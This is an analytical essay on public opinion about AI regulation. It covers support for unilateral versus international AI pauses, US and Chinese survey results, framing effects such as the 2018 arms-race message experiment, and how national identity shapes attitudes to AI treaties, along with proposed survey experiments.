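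Students at two elite universities don't represent China, and they had to give their WeChat accounts to get paid, which may have made them cautious. The researchers note that support for regulation and for cooperation matches government policy, so some students may have given the safe answer. The question about a pause was less political. The survey is two and a half years old, and China has since produced DeepSeek and become a stronger competitor.

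In an earlier Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organization in Beijing, 27% of respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 6% supported pausing all research into large models. Support for regulation was much higher, with 91% wanting a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

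No newer Chinese survey on a pause seems to have appeared. Chinese respondents to Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey barely favored safety over innovation and leaned towards national rules, which doesn't suggest growing demand for a mutual pause. There is little evidence that pressure from the Chinese public would bring one about. If American voters made their support conditional on China's agreement, China's leaders would have to agree without much public pressure to do so.

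### What climate experiments found

Researchers have tested whether citizens want their country to act on climate change only if others do. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They distinguished two ways to respond to countries that pollute. Under intrinsic reciprocity, a country restrains its use of fossil fuels if and only if others do the same. Under extrinsic reciprocity, it punishes polluters by other means, such as trade sanctions.

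Tingley and Tomz found that most people didn't think other countries' pollution was a good reason for their own country to pollute more. But people did support economic sanctions against polluting countries and were willing to shame them in international forums, especially if they were violating a treaty. The equivalent for AI would be to keep the safety rules at home and restrict chip sales to a country that has none.

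In *How Robust Is Public Support for Unilateral Climate Policy?* (2015), Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer concluded that Americans' and Indians' support for such policy was fairly robust and didn't depend strongly on what other countries did. This matters because people could reasonably refuse to pay for emissions cuts that other countries avoid.

These findings are compatible with Bechtel and Scheve's experiment, in which people preferred climate agreements with many members. People can prefer such agreements and still be willing to have their own country act alone. Bechtel and Scheve measured preferences between agreements, while Tingley and Tomz, and Bernauer and Gampfer, asked whether people would support action by their own country.

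### Whether the climate results apply to AI

The climate results apply best to AI limits that mainly protect people at home. Rules on hiring software or chatbots for children work in the country that adopts them, even if no other country follows. For such rules, *s* is nearly as large as *S*, and a rival gains little military strength from having weaker ones. If voters will pay for emission cuts that help the whole world, they will probably also pay for rules that help their own children.

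Every ton of carbon that a country avoids emitting reduces warming, whatever other countries do. The most powerful AI systems are different because one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster. A country could stop building them and still suffer if a rival builds the same system a few months later. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of situation a weakest-link problem and illustrated it with an island where each citizen builds a section of the sea wall. The lowest section determines whether the island floods, so there is little point in raising yours if your neighbor won't raise theirs.

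Americans' main worries about AI cross borders. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A domestic limit can't stop either if the people or agents use a foreign model. If American companies would otherwise reach a dangerous system first, an American pause would still prevent that danger for as long as their lead lasts. But only 12% of Americans think their country is ahead, so this argument is likely to persuade few of them.

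A rival's gain is also more threatening with AI than with climate change. Ignoring climate limits gives a country cheaper steel and electricity, which hurts its competitors' industries, but ignoring AI limits might give it better drones and cyberweapons, which could endanger its competitors' people. The nuclear freeze movement is a closer parallel. In 1982 most Americans favored a freeze by both superpowers, but support fell steeply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union would end up ahead. That suggests citizens may accept unilateral safety standards for AI but refuse a unilateral halt. The parallel is imperfect, though, because both sides already had nuclear weapons, and because most people use AI for everyday tasks such as writing e-mails.

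### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment on AI seems to have randomly assigned people to judge either a limit for their own country alone or the same limit for all major countries. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Every respondent would read that the United States should pause the development of AI systems more powerful than today's until independent experts can test them. A randomly assigned ending would specify whether the United States should do this alone or together with all other major countries.

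| Ending | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| No addition | What people assume when a poll doesn't specify who pauses |
| "even if China does not" | Acceptance of a unilateral measure |
| "even if China does not and gains a military advantage" | How much a threat to security reduces that acceptance |
| "as long as China does the same" | Acceptance of a reciprocal measure |
| "under an agreement among all major countries" | Acceptance of an international measure |

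Researchers would need about 1,570 people for each ending, or about 7,850 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two endings when support is near 50%. Detecting a ten-point difference would take roughly 390 people for each. They should also repeat the experiment with a milder measure, such as mandatory testing, because people may be willing to test alone but not to pause alone. Afterwards they should ask respondents whether they believed that China would keep its commitment, because low support for the reciprocal pause could mean either that people dislike pausing or that they expect China to cheat.

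If citizens would act only if others did, a majority would oppose pausing alone and a majority would support pausing together. If instead 65% supported a reciprocal pause and 55% a unilateral one, some people would support a pause only if others joined, but a government could still go first with majority support. Chinese respondents would need a version of the question with the two countries reversed, and the student survey suggests that both kinds of pause might get less than half support there.

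The version with no addition would also help to interpret the existing polls. If it drew about as much support as the reciprocal pause, the 45% to 51% support in Politico's poll would probably be for stopping together. If it drew about as much as the unilateral pause, those figures would already measure how many people are ready to go first.

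## How the description of a measure changes support

Most of the endings in the experiment proposed above would change the measure itself. A pause that depends on China is a different policy from one that doesn't, so people can support one and reject the other without contradicting themselves. A framing effect, by contrast, is a change in answers caused by describing the same measure differently.

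In the standard American example of how wording changes opinion, people support "assistance to the poor" more than "welfare", though both names can cover the same programs. Whether people object to a measure's wording or its cost matters to anyone drafting a law, because the sponsor can replace an unpopular word but has to rewrite the bill to change the cost.

Many descriptions add information without changing the text of the law. "Test AI models so that we stay ahead of China" adds a reason, and "test AI models, which will delay new medicines" adds a consequence. These additions tell readers something new or remind them of something they already knew. Most experiments on AI messages test descriptions of this kind.

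Small changes in wording do not always affect support. In June 2018, the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether AI, robots, or "AI and robots" require careful management, with the term chosen at random for each person. The shares agreeing were 84%, 82% and 82% respectively, according to the survey's *Topline questionnaire*, and the differences were small enough to be chance.

### What people assume about an "international" rule

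Respondents make assumptions about whatever a question leaves out, and different wordings can lead them to different assumptions. Two versions of a question are then not information equivalent. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that only 14% of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of this problem.

A survey experiment in July 2015 showed that changing one detail in a description can change what people assume about other facts. It recruited 3,080 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents read about a country that was building nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Some were told that the country was a democracy, and others that it wasn't. The researchers also asked about ten background facts, such as which region the country was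 in and whether it had been an American ally ten years earlier. In the simplest version of the experiment, the two groups gave different answers on all ten. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer, more Christian country that traded with the United States. They may therefore have been reluctant to attack it because they thought it was an ally.

The word "international" can mislead in the same way. Some respondents may assume that an international rule is stricter, because governments would only negotiate over a serious danger. Others may expect a weak compromise, higher costs or years of negotiation, or think the rule will work better because companies can't escape it by moving abroad.

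In their seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each topic with descriptions of its benefits and risks that were similar in length, described the options in parallel and neutral words, and used balanced answer scales. This kept one option from sounding more vivid than another. But the proposals specified only a rule's purpose, developer and level, so respondents had to guess its strictness, cost and speed. By Dafoe and colleagues' reasoning, a conjoint experiment controls beliefs only about the features it mentions and perhaps closely related ones.

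An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that "international" raises the share of people who expect a rule to work from 40% to 60%, and that expecting it to work makes people 25 points more likely to choose it. Suppose the word also raises the share who expect long delays from 30% to 50%, and that expecting delays makes people 10 points less likely to choose it. The measured effect is

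0.20 × 25 − 0.20 × 10 = 3 points,

even if nobody cares about the level of the rule for its own sake. That is about the size of the preference in the seven-country experiment.

People can reasonably prefer international rules because they expect them to work better. A government choosing between a treaty and a law would want to measure the whole effect, including any delays. But a preference based on an assumption can disappear when someone challenges the assumption, so it helps to know what people are assuming.

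Descriptions of a measure's purpose and effectiveness can together move opinion by much more than 3 points. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys on AI, describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 61% when the weapons were described as protecting American soldiers and outperforming the alternatives. It was 41% when they were described as being for attack and no more effective than the alternatives. Because both purpose and effectiveness changed, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the 20-point difference.

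### How to hold those assumptions constant

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Adding details about the country's trade, alliances and military strength made the groups' beliefs about those subjects and closely related ones more alike, though rarely identical, and left their other beliefs as different as before. A story in which chance decided the feature under study worked best. In it, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived and the democracy lasted, or died and the army took over. Readers then had little reason to think that the democracy and the dictatorship had differed before the shooting.

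A similar story could test opinions of an international AI rule. Every respondent reads that the United States has passed a law requiring independent tests of the strongest AI models. The tests take three months and cost the developer $5 million, a company that skips them pays a fixed fine, and the law takes effect in January. In the same week, twenty other governments vote together on adopting the same law. One group reads that the motion passed by one vote, and the other reads that it failed by one vote.

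The American rule has the same strictness, cost and starting date in both versions. The researchers would still ask respondents how strict and expensive they think it is, and how soon they think it would start, and the two groups' answers should match. Answers about how well the rule will work may reasonably differ, because twenty more countries have joined in one version. To remove that difference, the researchers would have to state in both versions how many accidents the rule is likely to prevent.

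Even this design could fail. In another of Dafoe and colleagues' tests, employees won or lost a subsidized childcare place in a lottery, and the winners still saw the company differently than the losers did, perhaps because they assumed that it offered more places. Respondents who read about a failed vote may likewise suspect that something is wrong with the rule. But better control doesn't always overturn a finding. In every version of the nuclear weapons experiment, Americans were less willing to attack a democracy.

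### The arms race experiment of 2018

An early test of messages about AI and international rivalry was part of the same June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. About a quarter of the respondents read nothing more. The others also read one of three messages:

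- **National advantage:** some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **Risks of an arms race:** the two countries may rush out military AI that they don't understand or can't control, with catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk warns that competition for AI superiority is the likeliest cause of a third world war.
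- **Common humanity:** the same warning about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but that researchers can also create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, for example through common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

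The table gives the share who agreed with each statement and the average answer on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), calculated from the published percentages.

| Message | More military AI: agreed | Average | Cooperation: agreed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 0.61 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| National advantage | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.46 |
| Risks of an arms race | 46.1% | 0.45 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
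| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.60 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

Only one message had a statistically significant effect. People who read about the risks of an arms race were less supportive of military investment, but hardly more supportive of cooperation. The message on national advantage did not raise support for investment, which may be because all participants had already read about an arms race. This also means the experiment can't show how a race frame compares with no race frame.

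Fear of a race can reduce support for racing without raising support for an agreement, because many people don't see the two as alternatives. Someone can want both better weapons and safety talks. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, and only −0.12 among those who read about the risks, according to the survey's *Additional data analysis results*. The warning also gave no reason to think that China would cooperate. On average, respondents put the chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI safe at 48%.

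The messages about risks and common humanity contained the same paragraph on accidents and differed only in their quotations, the first from Musk and the second from Hawking. Only the first changed support for military investment. Musk's words may have been more frightening, Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the difference may be due to chance. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both the speaker and the words differed.

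### What the 27% is a percentage of

Zhang and Dafoe report that the message on risks decreased agreement with military investment "by 27%". The share who agreed fell by about 3 percentage points, from 49% to 46%, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. A reader could easily misread the 27% as a fall of 27 percentage points, or as a quarter of supporters changing their minds.

The 27% is the relative drop in the average answer. The researchers scored answers from −2 to +2 and, as their *Methodology* appendix explains, gave "don't know" answers the average score of the whole sample. The message lowered the group's average from about 0.61 to about 0.45. The difference is 0.17 before rounding, or about 27% of 0.61.

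A percentage like this depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5%. It is fairer to compare the change with the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. The message lowered the average by about 0.15 standard deviations, which is a small effect.

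The difference might also be due to chance. Based on the published percentages, a difference this large would appear about 2% of the time if the message had no effect, and somewhat more often after accounting for survey weights. But Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two statements, and making six comparisons raises the odds that at least one shows a difference this large by chance. Elsewhere in the survey, they used a stricter threshold when they ran many tests at once. For six comparisons, that threshold would be about 0.8%, and the result would probably not meet it.

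### Two experiments with about 20 people per group

A researcher later posted two much smaller randomized experiments on an online forum. The first, with 39 Americans, asked people whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI and kept questioning their choices until most decided that nobody should have it. In the second, 40 people imagined being president after an AI breakthrough in China and decided whether to order a preemptive strike. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes toward international cooperation.

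Support was high from the start. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that no single country should control superintelligent AI averaged above 6, and agreement that a joint international project would be better than a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1. These ratings may be weak evidence of views on AI policy, because many people would object to one country having sole control of anything so powerful. About 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals ordered the strike, although the two groups' attitudes to cooperation were statistically indistinguishable.

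High starting scores can hide a message's effect, because people who already give the top answer can't go higher. This is called a ceiling effect. Suppose 20 people answer on a 7-point scale: ten give 7, five give 6, four give 5 and one gives 4, for an average of 6.2. If a message makes everyone one point more favorable, the ten who answered 7 still answer 7, so the average rises by only half a point, to 6.7.

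A ceiling can't hide a fall in support, but small groups can hide a change in either direction. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. With 20 people in each group, this comes to 0.89, or just over 0.9 by a more exact calculation. In the example above, the standard deviation is about 0.95, so the average would have to rise by about 0.85 points, when only 0.8 points remain below the top of the scale. (Answers spread less as they bunch at the top, so a very strong message might still show up.)

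An experiment with two groups of 20 would detect an effect the size of Zhang and Dafoe's 0.15 about 8% of the time, barely more often than it would find one that didn't exist. A reliable test would need about 700 people in each group. The two small experiments therefore rule out a large change in opinion on cooperation, but they don't show that messages have no effect on it.

### Eight questions about federal oversight

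Larger differences appear when pollsters ask about oversight in several ways. In its June 2026 survey of likely American voters, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI eight times.

| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
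| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Much of the range from 59% to 78%, which the institute presents as the effect of framing, comes from differences in substance. Someone who wants strict standards written by engineers could choose mandatory standards over no regulation and then choose companies over government. The three questions about supporting or opposing a single proposal are the most comparable, with figures of 71%, 65% and 59%. But these also differ in content, since a test for national security might not cover dangers that a safety test would. So wording alone probably accounts for less than the 12-point gap among these three, and each figure has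 a margin of error of about 4 points.

In each party, 72% supported mandatory safety testing, while 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing. If the two proposals are similar enough to compare, describing testing as a matter of national security was associated with support 7 points lower among Republicans and 16 points lower among Democrats, although the word "security" is often expected to win over conservatives.

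The alternative offered affected support more than any change in description did. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute found a similar effect for a ban on local data centers, which it worded identically both times. The ban got 57% when the alternative was data centers without AI rules and 38% when it was data centers with them. Neither gap is a framing effect, because neither the measure nor its description changed. Voters were choosing the option closest to what they wanted. An AI treaty would probably get much more support if the alternative were no rules than if it were a good national law.

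### Race frames and shared threats

No randomized experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared support for an AI safety measure described in terms of an AI race with support for the same measure described neutrally. America's New Majority Project came close in the earlier poll that asked about the Chinese Communist Party. After considering the threat of China becoming the leader in AI, 33% of respondents preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The project calls this "a 14% increase" from the first time it asked them. The earlier figure was 19% if this means 14 percentage points, or about 29% if it means a relative increase of 14%, which would be a change of only 4 points.

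The poll also had no control group that answered the question twice without hearing about China in between. Some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the pollster was testing.

A poll taken once, with a single wording, can't show how a description changes support. RAND notes that the American public's view "broadly aligns" with the White House's description of a competitive race for AI dominance, but the White House may have persuaded the public or adopted a description the public already liked. In Swartz's April 2026 survey, most voters chose stricter rules even though the question mentioned losing the lead to China. The survey had no version that left China out, so we don't know how much the mention reduced support.

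Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans on AI's effects on the environment. People who read a positive message about these effects became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Opponents of a safety measure may therefore be able to weaken support for it without mentioning safety, at least when people read the message just before being asked.

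Shared danger may be a poor way to get people's attention, even though it is the most obvious argument for an international measure. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about several AI risks on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, and the risk of human extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond most to things that could happen to them.

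Rules about children and jobs can work in one country alone. If the ranking is right, the most popular messages therefore suit domestic measures, and the least popular argument is about the problem that most needs an international agreement. I expect exceptions.

The study measured how likely a message was to mobilize people, not whether they would support a treaty, and it predates the alarm of September 2026.

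### Messages from political leaders

Most people hear about treaties from politicians. In *Legitimacy Politics*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) studied how praise or criticism from prominent figures affects people's views of international organizations. They argue that citizens know little about global politics and therefore rely on the opinions of people they trust.

In one experiment, almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States read messages about one of five bodies: the EU, the International Monetary Fund, the North American trade pact NAFTA, the UN and the World Trade Organization. The messages were positive or negative and came from member governments, campaign groups or the organizations themselves, as the chapter *Communication by Global Elites* explains. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020), an article on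 the same experiment, reports that governments and campaign groups had more influence than the organizations did.

Criticism changed opinions more than praise did in all three countries. Organizations that praised themselves did not change people's opinions, but those that admitted mistakes lost a good deal of support, probably because people believed the admissions. In the book's *Conclusion*, Dellmuth and Tallberg write that messages had more effect on views of the International Monetary Fund, the UN and the World Trade Organization than on views of the EU and NAFTA. They attribute this to years of public argument about the EU and NAFTA, which had left people with firmer opinions.

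A separate test of party positions used messages about NATO and the UN in Germany and the United States. Party positions affected Americans' views more than Germans', as one would expect because the two main American parties are further apart. But the significant effects were mostly among Democrats. Republicans responded when they also read that their party was united on the issue.

### A campaign against an international measure

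These results suggest that support for an international AI measure would be easier to damage than to build. A worldwide AI authority would be new, so few people would have firm opinions of it, and its own publicity would do little to defend it. Respondents in Gallego and colleagues' experiment preferred the UN as leader, but giving it the job wouldn't remove the problem, because criticism was effective against the UN too.

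American opponents of an international AI agreement would have strong arguments. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans and 66% of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI development. Opponents could also argue that an agreement would reduce American control over AI decisions, since support for slowing down AI fell sharply in Fathom's survey when it meant giving up that control.

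Most respondents in the University of Maryland survey on autonomous weapons favored a treaty even after reading arguments against it. But they also read arguments in favor, which might get less attention in a real campaign.

Whether a measure keeps its majority after a campaign against it also depends on how much support it had at the start. A 3-point drop, the size of the effect that the message on risks had in 2018, would reduce support for coordinating with other countries on AI rules from 51% of voters to 48%, but would leave the weapons treaty with a comfortable majority. A long campaign by well-known politicians could move more people than one short text, but nobody has measured this for AI. Dellmuth and Tallberg measured confidence in organizations, which can fall without reducing support for a particular rule.

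Party leaders might also disagree. Trump has both rejected "globalist regulation" and promised joint guardrails with Xi, which makes a united message difficult, a problem if Republicans respond mainly to a united party. An agreement that Trump signed might keep Republican support that a UN treaty with the same safety tests would lose.

Timing also matters because the effect of a message fades. In 2010, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on competing arguments about anti-terrorism law. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one. Treaties take years to negotiate and often end in a ratification vote, so opponents can save their strongest criticism for the final weeks. A domestic law can pass faster, which gives opponents less time, but they can still argue that it will let China pull ahead.

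## National identity and attitudes to cooperation

National feeling is a mixture of attitudes, and some of them give people reasons to support international AI measures. Politicians who campaign against treaties usually appeal to national feeling, as Trump does when he rejects "globalist regulation". But someone can love their country and want inspectors in every AI laboratory, including those at home, because a disaster abroad could harm their country too.

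### Five attitudes that pull in different directions

| Attitude | What a person might think | Reason to favor an international AI measure | Reason to oppose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to one's country | "I belong here and care what happens to it" | AI built abroad could harm the country | Foreign negotiators won't protect its workers |
| Belief in its superiority | "Others should be more like us" | Other countries would adopt our rules | Their rules would be worse than ours |
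| Concern for its sovereignty | "Our own parliament should have the last word" | Foreign AI companies already limit what parliament can decide | An international body could overrule parliament |
| Distrust of a rival | "They will cheat" | Inspections would reveal what the rival is building | The rival would sign and carry on |
| Identification with people everywhere | "I am a citizen of the world" | The harm could fall on anyone | Rich countries might write rules that hold poor ones back |

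National attachment is so common that it can't explain much of the disagreement about treaties. Huddy and Del Ponte (2019) start from social identity theory, the idea that people readily form group identities, and conclude that national identities are essential to the smooth running of a state. The other four attitudes are more likely to divide people.

Attachment to one's country may even increase support for international cooperation. Herrmann, Isernia and Segatti (2009), in *Attachment to the Nation and International Relations*, surveyed Italians and Americans about working with the UN to contain Iran's nuclear program and the crisis in Darfur. People who were more attached to their country supported military options less and cooperation more, as long as their attachment didn't come with chauvinism or a culturally exclusive idea of the nation.

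*National glorification and attachment differentially predict support for intergroup conflict resolution* reports a similar split in six countries. Glorification, which is close to a belief in national superiority, was associated with support for military responses to conflict, and attachment with support for diplomatic ones. An AI treaty is a diplomatic response, so attachment might raise support for one and glorification might lower it. No published survey seems to have tested this for AI treaties.

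### What trade and offshoring suggest

Researchers have tested several of these attitudes together on trade. Mansfield and Mutz (2009), in *Support for Free Trade*, used a 2007 online survey of Americans who were working or temporarily unemployed. They measured support for trade on a scale from 1 to 4 and built three scales of attitudes to outsiders:

- **Isolationism:** whether the United States should stay out of world affairs or help solve problems abroad.
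- **Ethnocentrism:** how much harder-working, more efficient and more trustworthy people thought their own racial or ethnic group was than others.
- **Nationalism:** whether American culture is superior, whether the world would be better if others were more like Americans, and whether the respondent would rather be American than anything else.

A one-standard-deviation increase in isolationism was associated with 0.10 points less support for trade, and the same increase in ethnocentrism with 0.03 points less. Nationalism had no clear effect. People with more schooling supported trade more, but most of the gap disappeared once the model included measures of these three attitudes. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes the study's conclusion that the link between education and support for trade reflects "anxieties about involvement with out-groups" more than skills.

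The nationalism scale may have shown no effect because it combined attachment to being American with the belief that American culture is superior, which is a claim about other people. If attachment makes people friendlier to cooperation and a sense of superiority makes them less friendly, combining the two could hide both effects. The issue matters too. *US vs. Them*, a study of offshore outsourcing, found that people with a sense of national superiority were particularly hostile to it.

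Beliefs about how trade affects the national economy mattered more than any of the three scales. Each step up a five-point scale, from "trade has hurt the economy a lot" to "trade has helped it a lot", was associated with 0.25 points more support. People's wages and whether their industry exported goods or competed with imports made no clear difference. If people judge AI agreements the same way, they will ask whether an agreement is good for the country, and advocates will find it harder to win support by presenting it as a national sacrifice for the world's benefit.

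AI seems to provoke less anxiety about outsiders than offshoring does. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which 6,000 people in the United States and Canada judged offshoring and generative AI with varying effects on jobs and prices. Respondents, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring, and they cared about prices at least as much as jobs. A likely reason for the preference, given by Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, is that offshoring, unlike automation, benefits an identifiable group of outsiders.

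National feeling can also lead people to favor AI. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) note in a summary of their research, *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, that the Parti Québécois, a Canadian separatist party, proposed replacing immigrant workers with automation and robots. A voter who likes that idea has a reason to oppose limits on AI, whether domestic or international.

Opponents of a domestic safety law therefore have no obvious foreign group to blame, whereas opponents of a treaty with China do, as with a trade agreement. This is an inference from how people react to AI, because Magistro and colleagues did not ask about international AI rules.

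### Wanting both to lead and to share control

Some people want their country to lead the world in AI and also want several countries to oversee it, and many Americans must be among them. Pew Research Center found that 77% of Americans think it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead in AI, and 51% of voters in the Fox News poll wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries. If views were distributed the same way in both samples, at least 28% of people held both positions. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 86% and 54%, so on the same assumption at least 40% held both.

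Attachment to the country or distrust of a rival can explain why an American would want the United States both to lead in AI and to accept foreign oversight. Someone who cares about the country may want it to have the best technology and be safe from everyone else's. Someone who distrusts China may see a lead and inspections as different kinds of protection against it. Belief in American superiority alone would explain the wish to lead, but it gives no reason to accept foreign overseers unless they follow American rules. Identification with people everywhere gives a reason to accept oversight but not to want to lead.

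The two wishes conflict only when a proposal forces a choice, and different details would force it for different reasons. Pollsters could describe multinational oversight of AI and then add one of these details at random:

- **The overseers can order an American company to stop training a model.** A drop in support would point to concern for sovereignty.
- **Some of the inspectors are Chinese.** A drop would point to distrust of a rival.
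- **The agreement keeps American and Chinese models equally capable.** A drop would point to the wish to lead, whether it comes from pride or from fear.

Without such details, respondents may take "multinational" to mean an American-led alliance, which would require little compromise from someone who wants the United States to lead. RAND's respondents may have had this in mind when they chose a multinational partnership.

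A survey on military AI also suggests that support for national strength and faith in international rules often go together. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale of 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, which was the least popular use in every country.

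Support for military AI was 0.10 points higher for each extra point of confidence that international rules secure peace, spread prosperity and manage crises. The researchers had expected people with little confidence in the rules to want military AI more, as protection in a lawless world. Belief in the benefits of AI had the strongest association with support, at 0.45 points, followed by willingness to use military force, at 0.17.

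This result may arise partly because some respondents give high answers to everything. That would also explain why belief that AI is dangerous went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, which was again the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Jungherr and colleagues suggest other explanations for this second result, such as that people who find AI dangerous don't want other countries' armies to be the only ones that have it.

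In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI. Americans and Britons who trusted the United States more were also more supportive. Trust in China was not clearly associated with support in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. The associations were small, at most 0.06 points for each point of trust, and support for military AI is not the same as opposition to a treaty. Still, they suggest that distrust of a distant rival affects opinion less than distrust of one fighting a war nearby.

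### What the sovereignty question can show

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who would cooperate on global problems "even if this reduces" their country's sovereignty also tended to favour international AI rules. The first attitude nearly implies the second, because international rules are one way of cooperating on a global problem, so the link explains little about why people support such rules.

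The result indicates that people treat AI much as they treat other global problems. They could instead have supported cooperation on climate change but wanted to keep AI, as a strategic technology, under national control. The result also suggests that respondents took the choices seriously, because random clicking would have produced no pattern.

The survey question about sovereignty can't show why people agree or disagree with its statement. Someone may reject the statement because they think their country is superior, distrust its rivals, or want to cooperate only if their country gives up no sovereignty. The question combines cooperation and the loss of sovereignty in one sentence, so people in the last group have no good answer. All respondents also answered it shortly before choosing between proposals, and some may have tried to make their choices consistent with their answer.

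In the correlations published with the experiment, people's internationalism was almost unrelated to their confidence in their own government (0.01), so it doesn't simply reflect distrust of that government. Internationalism correlated most strongly with support for regulating AI at all (0.23), though this may be partly because both were measured with agree-or-disagree questions.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked whether people felt more like citizens of their country or of the world. This question is less closely tied to AI policy and would be a better test of identity, but their published breakdowns don't use the answers. It also has problems, because it came after the experiment and because it puts the two identities at opposite ends of one scale. Someone strongly attached to both would have to choose the middle, as would someone attached to neither. Two separate questions would avoid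 this.

### What an experiment on identity would add

An experiment can prime an identity by bringing it to mind in a randomly chosen group just before the main question, rather than comparing people who already differ. No published experiment seems to have primed national identity and then asked about AI rules. The closest is the 2018 experiment with the message quoting Stephen Hawking, but that message also warned of catastrophic accidents, so the experiment didn't test identity alone.

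A cleaner experiment would ask one group to write three sentences about what they value in being American, a second about what they share with people in other countries, and a third about their last vacation. Everyone would then choose between national and international testing of AI models. A difference between the groups would show that thinking about the nation changes the choice. A null result would be harder to interpret, because people strongly attached to their country may think about it whenever they read the word "international". The researchers would also have to read the answers, because someone who writes about the army may react differently from someone who writes about founding the United Nations.

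An experimental design used for trade could separate pride in one's own country from the wish to beat another, which priming can't do. *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* describes an experiment that independently varied a policy's benefits for the respondent's country and for other countries. In an AI version, the United States and China would adopt the same safety tests, and the yearly cost to each country's companies would be randomly and separately set at $1 billion or $3 billion.

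If two agreements provided the same safety and each cost the United States $1 billion, Americans who cared only about their own country would not mind whether China paid $1 billion or $3 billion. A preference for the agreement that cost China more would therefore be evidence of rivalry. If Americans rejected both agreements, rivalry would not be the main obstacle.

### Why Americans and Chinese differ from the other five publics

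In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans were evenly split, while Chinese respondents leaned towards national rules. The American estimate is closer to the German one (3.8 points away) than to the Chinese one (4.4 points away), so a single cause for the American and Chinese results would also have to explain why the two publics differ so much.

The United States and China also have too much in common for a comparison of seven countries to isolate one cause. They have the largest economies and military budgets, and each is the other's main rival. Their citizens may be less supportive of international rules in general because great powers can often get their way without them. Asking the same people about rules on climate or pandemics would help test this. If Americans and Chinese were also less supportive of those rules, the AI race probably wouldn't be the reason for their lower support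 for AI rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg favor countries' positions in the AI race as the explanation for the differences between countries, and compare the result to findings that trade preferences reflect countries' competitive positions. The study they cite, by Mansfield and Mutz, surveyed only Americans, so it can't show a difference between countries. It did find that people judge trade by what they think it does to their country, which suggests that people's beliefs about their country's position in AI matter more than its actual position.

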